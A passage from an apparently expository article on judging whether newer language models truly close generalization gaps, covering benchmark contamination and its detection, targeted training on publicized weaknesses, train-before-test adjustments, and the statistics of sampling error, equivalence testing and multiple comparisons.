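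Other benchmarks gave different results. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the half they came from and 7.2 points on the other half. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates didn't help with the held-out items, and one version lowered accuracy. The model in that experiment was already contaminated, because Olmo 3's training data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word. The developers have since fixed this.

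In another experiment, the team mixed duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary training data at a rate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each test item. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher in accuracy on the held-out half than they did when trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, about half of the difference came from the clean-data model getting worse late in training. The duplication rate was taken from MBPP, whose exercises are common programming tasks, and it may be too high for other tests, since the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR items.

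The gains on held-out items are a problem for any shifted test made of new items in the old style, including GSM1k. Training on semantic duplicates of the old items could raise scores on both the old and new tests, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the model can handle a less familiar kind of problem.

### What exact copies did in a controlled study

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately leaked the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems, into training data. They trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test and its solutions. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at around 100.

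The models had learned nothing they could use on other problems. When the team reworded the questions or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, about the same as for models that had never seen the test. The effect is much narrower than the one on MuSR. One likely reason is that these models were far too small to solve competition problems, so they could score only by memorizing.

Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies of the test, but additional training on fresh text reduced this benefit. A newer release is often both larger and trained on more text, so even an outsider who knows that a test has leaked can't easily tell whether the leak raised the newer model's score more than the older one's.

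Scores also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few or no copies of the test, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Changing the temperature between model generations can therefore change the apparent effect of a leak.

### ConStat

A tester without access to the training data can still look for a leak in the scores. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, check whether a model does better on a public benchmark than its results on similar material would suggest. Their method has five steps:

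1. Choose reference models. The paper uses 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random and so can't be contaminated.
2. Choose a reference benchmark for the same skill. It can consist of reworded versions of the public items, new items of the same kind, or a different existing benchmark.
3. Correct for difficulty. Rank the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately, pair the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the public one.
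4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the public one. It actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap test. Draw reference models and test items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the inflation many times. In the illustration, the p-value is 0.01%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

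The researchers tested this on models they had contaminated themselves. When the reference benchmark consisted of new items, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation (r² = 0.94). Among public models, it estimated inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8k and 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles.

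The choice of reference benchmark can mislead. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to have a GSM8k score inflated by 36 points when the reference was MathQA, another maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was the cause, since models could reason before answering on GSM8k but had to give an immediate multiple-choice answer on the team's version of MathQA.

ConStat defines contamination as a high score that doesn't carry over to similar material, whatever the cause. The shifted test shouldn't serve as its reference benchmark, because a model that simply generalizes worse than the reference models would then look contaminated. To separate leaks from poor generalization, the tester needs fresh standard items to check the standard score and fresh shifted items to check the shifted score.

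ConStat also detects little if all the reference models are similarly contaminated. If leaks have added about 4 points to every reference model's score on the public benchmark, the curve includes those points, and a new model with the same inflation appears uncontaminated. The researchers tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B, but this check only finds models that differ from the rest.

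Models trained before the benchmark's publication would make better references, but few are available. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found none for 9 of the 11 benchmarks in a dataset of 12 models. A larger dataset of 69 models had a few, but they were so old and weak that the estimated effect of a leak changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged the results.

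Xiao and Cheng then compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded items. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and they conclude that leaks mostly inflate all models' scores by similar amounts. The result would also be expected if little had leaked, or if the reworded items had become as familiar as the originals. The second explanation is possible because, in their own checks, the comparison missed models trained on reworded items, and only newly written items exposed them.

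Stable rankings don't guarantee a correct gap either. If 20% of both tests leaked to every model in the opening example, the ranking would stay the same, but the gap would fall from 16 points to 12.8.

### Comparing tasks that have been public for different lengths of time

If a test leaks over time, newer models should improve more on the tasks that have been public longest. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in a benchmark for building games on Roblox. The benchmark includes 46 tasks released in October 2025, whose solutions are still private, and 38 released in April 2026, whose solutions are public.

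For each of 13 models, the team subtracted the success rate on the April tasks from the success rate on the October tasks. They then calculated how this difference changed from older to newer models in the same family. One batch can be harder without biasing this calculation, provided that better models would normally improve equally on both.

| Model family | Change in the October advantage |
|---|---|
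| GPT | +2.9 points |
| Claude | +0.7 points |
| GLM | −1.6 points |
| Gemini | −5.8 points |

A positive number means newer models improved more on the October tasks. The average is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0, so there is no consistent sign that the older tasks have leaked.

Newer models could still have memorized some of the October tasks. With a success rate of about 45%, memorizing about 9% of the tasks would raise their score by 5 points, which is within the interval. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) stresses that anyone checking for leaks should state how large a leaked share the check can rule out, and this check can't rule out a modest share.

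Turkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a leak that helps both generations equally. A leak of the April solutions would favour the newer models on the April tasks and could hide a leak of the October ones. But the team ran the models between May and July 2026, so the April tasks may have been too recent for any model to have trained on them.

### Private, freshly generated and dated tests

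Keeping a test private stops its items from leaking, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it prevents no other kind of exposure. A model may still have read the source documents, learned the outcome of an event, or seen many problems with the same structure. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that private tests also make it harder for other researchers to check the results.

A single comparison of public and private items isn't enough to show whether test material has leaked, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public and 112 private items, and models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public ones. *AusClinBench* states that this is not a test of contamination. The public items may just be harder, which could hide the benefit of a leak.

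A model can't recite a memorized answer to a freshly generated item, such as an old problem with new names and numbers, but it can still recognize the template. If a language model writes the new items, they may also be easier for that model than for others, so Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using them to check that model.

A dated test uses material from after the models' training data ends, such as problems from a recent competition. The training data therefore can't contain copies of those items or knowledge of later events, but the new problems may still resemble old ones. Dated tests also need constant updating, and editions may differ in difficulty. If an old model was tested on last year's edition and its successor on this year's, a change in the gap could come from the items rather than the models.

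Running both generations on the newest edition solves that problem if the old model is still available. Every item on both the standard and the shifted test then has to be newer than the newest model's training data. If only the shifted test used recent items, the standard test's items could still leak into training data, which would widen the newer model's gap.

Where dated material isn't available, testers can expand the reserve of unused items described earlier to a random half of each test and publish only the other half. If the published halves leak, testers can still calculate the gap from the private halves.

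The MuSR results show that this isn't sufficient, because training on duplicates of some items can raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend adding a control benchmark that tests the same skill and on which the model scores well above chance. If a newer model improves on both private halves but not on the control, it may have improved only on the kinds of problem in the original tests.

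## Training aimed at the tested weakness between releases

A developer can raise a score without leaked test items. Once researchers publicize a failure, the developer can generate thousands of similar problems and train the next release on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of optimization "benchmaxxing" to distinguish it from leaks.

Training aimed at a tested weakness can actually fix it. If a model used to fail at adding long numbers and now gets new sums right, it is more useful to anyone with long numbers to add. But the improvement may be weak evidence of how the model handles other unfamiliar material, because the training made this one kind of problem familiar. As with semantic duplicates, testing on private or freshly written items of the same kind won't distinguish this targeted improvement from a broader one.

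Some developers disclose such training. LoopLM's developers say in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that its later training data contained the practice problems published with several benchmarks, including GSM8K. GSM8K was also the only benchmark on which LoopLM didn't trail a model trained on 25 times as much text. Developers can also build on a model that someone else has already trained on benchmark examples. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) reports that some of its Icelandic models started from one trained on English practice examples for WinoGrande, a reasoning test, so removing test items from the Icelandic text couldn't undo that earlier exposure.

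### Giving older and newer models the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much of the progress between older and newer models comes from such training. They compared 56 base models (models not yet tuned for chat) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The older group, trained before November 2023, included Pythia and Llama 2. The newer group included Qwen 1.5, Gemma and Llama 3 8B. They chose that date because in late 2023 developers began to report practices such as mixing instruction examples into the pretraining text or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

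Newer models often use more computing power, so the team compared models at equal pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this measure, Llama 2 70B (2 trillion tokens) and Llama 3 8B (15 trillion) are close, at 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is compute, c is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. "New" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

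Every model then received the same extra training and was tested again. The training for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the training for GSM8K used about 600,000 maths problems.

| Difference at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older models after the same training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
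| Lead of older models with extra training over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Both of these groups after further training for all | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The half-point differences are not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training than newer ones, as they would if the newer ones had already had similar training. The last two rows show that training on the task can produce a lead of the observed size and that the adjustment can remove it.

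Memorized test items are a less likely explanation. The newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, when the team listed the four answers and asked for a letter. They had no significant lead on the same questions when the team compared the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer, so they had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when the team switched from letters to answer text.

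The results compare models at equal compute, so newer models could still be better overall. A new flagship trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor should still beat it. The models tested are now old, and none was a reasoning model. In a further test of 36 chat models, the newer models' lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

The adjustment reduced the lead less on some harder benchmarks, from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The remaining lead could be real progress, or the extra training may have been too different from the tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. On a version of MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the adjustment reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant.

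### Sudden improvement that came from the training data

The same training lowered the scale at which abilities seemed to emerge. Without it, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 10²² calculations, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and then improved quickly. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and compute alone explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%. On GSM8K, the point at which scores began to improve fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000 examples.

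The team used accuracy throughout, so scoring can't explain this change. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not remove the jump on MMLU. When a gap closes suddenly between two releases, the reason may therefore be that the developer added practice problems, even if the score gives partial credit.

Testers could apply Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method to a generalization gap, though the original work did not measure one. They would train both generations on the same practice problems, some like the standard test and some like the shifted test, and then measure the gaps again. If the newer model's smaller gap was due to targeted training, the difference between the generations should mostly disappear. If the difference remains, and the practice training was long and relevant enough, the newer model has some other advantage. The new gaps no longer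 measure generalization, because the practice training has made the shifted test familiar to both models.

### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 models, and then ranked the models on each benchmark.

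Average agreement between benchmark rankings, measured with Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

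This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. The training could also have created the agreement by erasing real differences between models, but a test of base models before any extra training counts against that. The team measured how well these models predicted text written in 2025, after their release, and the resulting ranking closely matched the rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78. The match was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51).

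As with leaked tests, consistent rankings don't reveal the size of a generalization gap.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Train-before-test needs practice problems, and many benchmarks have none. The choice of problems also affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the source.

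Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

1. The model practises on the one labelled question and gets a reward for each correct answer. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, whether or not it is, and answers that match it earn a reward.
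3. The tester scores the trained model on the test in the usual way.

The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The choice of labelled question changed MATH-500 accuracy by less than a point. To check whether the models were merely adapting to particular test questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

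In the published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained further for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the original. That lead almost disappeared after the new procedure, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage. A smaller comparison, with Llama 3.2 3B, reports scores on MATH-500.

| Model | Published score | After the procedure |
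|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% |

A base model whose score rises from 0.6% to 40.5% after so little outside help probably had much of the ability already. But the published scores came from other papers, while Wang and Heckel used their own prompts and limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, so some of the narrowing may come from the difference in test setup. The reasoning-trained version scored lower after the procedure, which also suggests that the conditions differed.

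The method can fail when a model's most common answer is wrong. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped the first step learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs rarely look the same. In one test on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while training on practice problems took 32 times as long.

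### Potential performance and the model people use

One objection to all these methods is that nobody uses the retrained models. Someone who pays for a chatbot gets the release as it is, including any targeted training the developer gave it. If the old release fails at a task and the new one succeeds, the new one is more useful to that person for the task, even if the old one could have learned it.

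Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use. They recommend their method for comparing models' "potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, because many organizations adapt models before deploying them. On their leaderboard, LM-Harmony, they compare choosing a model to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the test and a stronger student who came unprepared.

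Both measurements help show whether a gap is shrinking. The ordinary scores show whether the new release fails less often on the shifted test, and the scores after equal training help show whether it has an advantage beyond practice. A model trained heavily for the test may still be the better choice if it will be used on the same problems.

### What testers can do with closed models

Zhang and colleagues blame some companies for making it hard for outsiders to train their models, and hope their method will give those companies a reason to change. If a company offers fine-tuning for both generations, testers can train both on the same practice problems. But the company may have trained on proprietary problems that outsiders can't match, a limitation Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledged in a 2024 preprint of their paper.

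Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a weak substitute for extensive practice on the task. In the 2025 study, the MMLU and GSM8K prompts each included five examples, and the newer models still led by 7 and 19 points, respectively.

A better option, which needs no training, is to test the same weakness in several forms that nobody has publicized and see whether the improvement appears in those forms too. Comparing answer letters with answer text was a check of this kind, and the newer models led in only one of the two forms.

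*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how narrow an improvement can be. It compared a base model with versions fine-tuned on Greek reasoning examples. On GSM8K problems that a commercial model had translated into Greek, two of the fine-tuned versions scored about 95% and the base model scored 90.7%. On 250 problems translated by people, those two versions scored about 94% and the base model scored 95.6%. The same commercial model had produced both the translations and the maths training examples, so the fine-tuned versions had been trained on its style of Greek. The test problems themselves were not in the training data, so a search for leaked items would have found nothing.

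*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used altered tasks from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops are consistent with targeted training, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Running the models' predecessors on both versions would help separate the two explanations.

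### An invented example of a narrow and a broad repair

Suppose researchers publicize that a model ignores late corrections. Given a recipe for four people and a note at the end that six are coming, it still calculates for four. Testers privately write two other forms of the problem, one about a train journey with a changed departure time and the other about a work rota with a changed staff list. Without a correction, the old model solves 90% of the problems in each form, and two possible successors each solve 91%. All the numbers are invented.

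| Problems with a late correction | Old model | Successor with a narrow repair | Successor with a broad improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes (publicized) | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Train journeys (private) | 42% | 45% | 72% |
| Work rotas (private) | 38% | 41% | 70% |

On the recipes, the gap falls from 50 points to 1 for the first successor and to 16 for the second, so the narrow repair looks better. On the two private forms, the average gap falls from 50 points to 48 for the first successor and to 20 for the second, so only the second has become much better at using late corrections in general.

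The old model did about equally badly on all three forms, so its successors had about the same room to improve on each. The private forms should also differ from the publicized one in more than names and numbers, because practice on recipes will probably help with other recipes.

A developer who trained on corrections in recipes, journeys and rotas would get the same test results as one whose model had improved more generally. Testers can't rule out this targeted training, but it becomes a less likely explanation as they add forms that a developer would have had no reason to anticipate. Ten forms with 50 problems each are better for this purpose than two forms with 250 each. The forms need to stay private until the testers have run both generations, because developers could train on them once they were published.

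## Sampling error and the power to detect a change in the gap

Chance can also make a gap seem to shrink. Comparing two generations requires four accuracies, one for each model on each test, and all four would have been slightly different with another set of equally good items. The change in the gap combines the errors in all four, so it is less certain than any single score.

### The error in a change of the gap

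If a model answers n unrelated items and gets a share p of them right, the typical size of the error in its score (the standard error) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, this is 1.26 points. Let s and t be the old model's standard and shifted accuracy, and S and T the new model's. The gap has then shrunk by

change = (s − t) − (S − T)

If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the change is

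SE(change) = √(SE(s)² + SE(t)² + SE(S)² + SE(T)²)

With 1,000 items per test and all four accuracies near 80%, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5 points.

Testers also need to know the comparison's power, the probability that a real change of a given size will produce a statistically significant result. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the real change has to be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(change), or about 7 points here.

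Testing both models on the same items improves on this. Models tend to find the same items hard, so an unusually easy set of items raises both scores, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items, the formula becomes

SE(change) = √(SE(s)² + SE(S)² − 2r · SE(s) · SE(S) + SE(t)² + SE(T)² − 2r · SE(t) · SE(T))

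| 1,000 items per test, accuracies near 80% | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the change | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 95% interval | ± 5.0 points | ± 3.5 points |
| Change needed for 80% power | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Items per test needed to detect a 2-point change | 12,600 | 6,300 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for models of similar accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 when the two are equally accurate. Generations that are far apart in accuracy can't reach 0.5. If the old model gets 60% of the items right and the new one 95%, the correlation is at most 0.28, even if the new model solves everything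 the old one does.

Effective robustness can be much less certain than the change in the gap. In the earlier worked example, a model scored 80% on the standard test and 64% on the shifted one, and its successor scored 95% and 92%. With 1,000 items per test, the gap narrowed by 13 points, plus or minus 4.4 even without pairing. But the successor's effective robustness of 2.6 points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.8, before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. At 95% standard accuracy, the baseline rises by about 2 points for each extra point on the standard test, so an error in the standard score shifts effective robustness by about twice as much.

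### Which items, and which answers

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar items. A different draw would give a different score (item sampling). A model's answers to the same item can also vary from one attempt to the next (answer sampling). If the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of its average score is

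variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Sampling more answers per item reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Wang found that answer sampling usually adds more error than item sampling to the measured difference between two models, so collecting repeated answers to each item is worthwhile. Wang also estimates how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant.

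| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate errors, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate errors, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

The spread of scores across repeated runs of a test measures only the variation from sampling the model's answers. Reporting it as the margin of error is a common mistake because it omits the variation from the choice of items. A model that always gives the same answers would have a spread of zero, but its score would still change on a new set of items.

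Lowering the temperature to make answers less random isn't a good solution either. A model that was right 60% of the time on one true-or-false question and 40% on another may then always get the first right and the second wrong. This increases the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, that variance triples.

Miller also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, but the calculation contains an error. If two scores each have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, their difference has a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so about 730 questions would be enough. A change in the gap involves two such differences, one on each test, and would need about 1,450 questions per test.

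### Related items

All these formulas assume the items are unrelated. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or including many versions of one problem. Suppose a test has 100 problems with 50 versions each, and a model's results on two versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. The 5,000 items then contain about as much information as 196 unrelated ones.

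The remedy is to calculate *clustered* standard errors, which treat each group of related items as the unit. When Miller did this for Anthropic models on real tests, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates the same 250 maths problems into ten languages.

The second figure, 1.62 points, allows a rough check on Xu and colleagues' results from MGSM-Pro, an extension of MGSM. If all four scores had independent standard errors of that size, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. Chance is then unlikely to explain the 8.4-point narrowing from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.0 Flash, but the 0.2-point widening from 2.0 to 2.5 is too small to be evidence of a change.

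When the shifted items are variants of the standard ones, a tester can deal with pairing and clustering in one step. For each original problem, the tester calculates the old model's gap minus the new model's gap, averaging over variants and repeated answers. If d is this difference, then

SE(change) = standard deviation of d / √(number of original problems)

For the relative gap or the odds ratio, the tester can use a bootstrap that draws whole problems.

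### Errors that more items cannot reduce

Adding items doesn't reduce an error that affects every item in the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined tests in which one language model judges another's answers. The choice of judge and the wording of the prompt both affected the results, but ordinary standard errors don't account for either. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a score that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

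Suppose prompt wording adds an error of 2 points to the change in the gap. With the paired design above, the total standard error is 2.7 points for 1,000 items per test and still 2.1 points for 10,000. Averaging over several prompts would reduce the error more than adding items.

The main source of noise differs between tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which studied whether fine-tuning makes models more willing to misbehave, found that most of the noise came from variability in the tested model and little from the judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. They may not cancel between generations if the judge prefers the newer model's style.

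### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on GSM-Symbolic, using 50 sets that each contained one variant of each of the 100 original problems. Besides lower average scores, they reported large differences between sets. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was toward the high end of the scores on the variants. The paper suggests that some originals had leaked into training data, and hypothesizes that the models copy reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning.

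The differences between sets are no larger than chance would produce. If a model has a 79% chance of solving any problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The originals are also a single set of 100, so a model's score on them could easily be a few points above its average on the variants. A month after the paper appeared, *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used it as a case study in the need for basic statistics.

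Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and fitted this formula to each model's answers:

logit(chance of a correct answer) = a + b · variant + u

Here "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, u is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each of the 100 problems, and b is the effect of changing the names and numbers. To estimate the uncertainty in b, they refitted the formula to 2,000 bootstrap samples. They drew whole problems with all their variants, so that the 5,000 variants weren't treated as independent.

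Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The change was significant for eight models, with drops from 6.9 points for Mathstral 7B to 20.3 for Microsoft's phi-2. Using a simpler method at first, the team had found significant changes for two more models.

They then added the size of the numbers to the formula, because the variants had larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to avoid. With this change, the effect of the variants stayed significant for only four of the eight models.

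The adjustment does not show that large numbers explain the whole drop for the other four models. For Gemma 2B, the odds of solving a variant were 0.42 times the odds of solving the original before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards. The estimate changed little, but the result was no longer significant because it had only just been significant before.

The team also gave the eight models four other prompts. Two changed the wording of the worked solutions, and one of these added headings for the given facts and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, so a computer did the arithmetic. With these prompts, five of the eight models showed no significant drop. Phi-2 still lost 8 and 17 points with the two reworded prompts but had no significant drop when it wrote programs, which suggests its weakness was arithmetic.

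Llama 3 8B's results are harder to interpret. The reworded prompts reduced its accuracy on the originals from 55% to 21% and 16%, partly because it often returned an empty answer. Scores this low leave little room for a drop, so the absence of one is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

The re-evaluation undermines the claim that every model got worse because language models can't reason, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no gap. With 100 original problems, an observed drop had to be about 7 points to be significant, so a real drop had to be roughly 10 points for the study to have 80% power to detect it. For Phi-3-medium, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, which includes both a severe drop and a clear improvement.

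Nineteen of the 20 scores fell, which also suggests a real effect shared by many models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the models took the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be easy versions, every score would fall together. Larger numbers and leaked originals could also have lowered most of the scores. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the problems with added irrelevant statements, on which Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported drops of up to 65%. They also tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters and none of the more recent models, so the dispute does not settle how current models would do.

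### Significant in one generation and not in the next

A tester could easily report a closed gap by mistake. In the re-evaluation, Mistral 7B Instruct version 0.1 lost 8.5 points on the variants (p = 0.025), and version 0.3 lost 6.7 points (p = 0.072). Only the first drop was significant, so someone who tested each version separately might write that the older one has a gap and the newer one doesn't.

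The gap shrank by 1.9 points. Judging by the p-values, each gap has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the change has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a widening of about 8 points to a narrowing of about 12. Pairing the versions by problem would probably shorten the interval, but the change would still need its own test.

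### Testing many models

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Holm's method controls this chance by ranking the p-values and multiplying the smallest by 20, the next by 19 and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. After this correction, only phi-2 had a significant drop in the re-evaluation.

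The other seven drops may still be real. If no model had a real drop, we would expect about one significant result in 20 tests, not eight. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Even on a test that large, three of the eight differences between neighbours in the ranking were significant before correction for all 36 possible comparisons but not after it. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which might have made more of the differences significant.

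The correction has to cover every comparison a tester ran, including unreported ones. Someone who compares six pairs of generations on four shifted tests has run 24 comparisons, and the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.002 to count as significant. In the paired example with 1,000 items per test, the change needed for 80% power then rises from 5 points to 7. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids this loss of power.

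### Showing that a gap has closed

When a measured gap is not statistically significant, the true gap may be zero, or the test may be too small to detect it. To claim that a gap has closed, testers need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance on the largest gap that would still count as closed, then check whether the whole confidence interval is below that limit. Kaplan sets such limits in advance, and when he detects no change, he reports how large a change the test could have missed.

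The table uses a limit of 2 points and invented results for three models with accuracies near 80%.

| Items per test | Measured gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | Not significant, but not shown to be closed |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.2 to 1.8 | Significant, but small enough to count as closed |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 2.5 to 9.5 | Still open |

The first two models have the same measured gap, but a tester who looked only at significance would conclude that the gap had closed for the wrong model.

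Showing that a gap is closed takes many test items. If the true gap is zero and any gap under 2 points counts as closed, a tester whose model scores about 80% needs about 6,300 unrelated items per test for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is closed. At 95% accuracy, the tester needs about 1,900, which is still more than the 1,205 in GSM1k. With a 5-point limit, about 1,000 items are enough at 80% accuracy, but a gap of 4 points could then count as closed.

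The limit should come from the intended use. A company that can correct 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 tasks might choose a limit of 2 percentage points. A tester who picks the limit after seeing the interval can make almost any gap look closed.

Kaplan also runs a *null test*, comparing two independent samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. The same test works for a gap. If two runs of one model on the same items give gaps 3 points apart, a 3-point narrowing between generations could easily be noise. Agreement between the runs is less informative because both use the same items.

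Intervals based only on sampling error do not account for a difference in difficulty between the two tests. If the tests differ in difficulty, adding items narrows the interval without correcting the error in the estimated gap.

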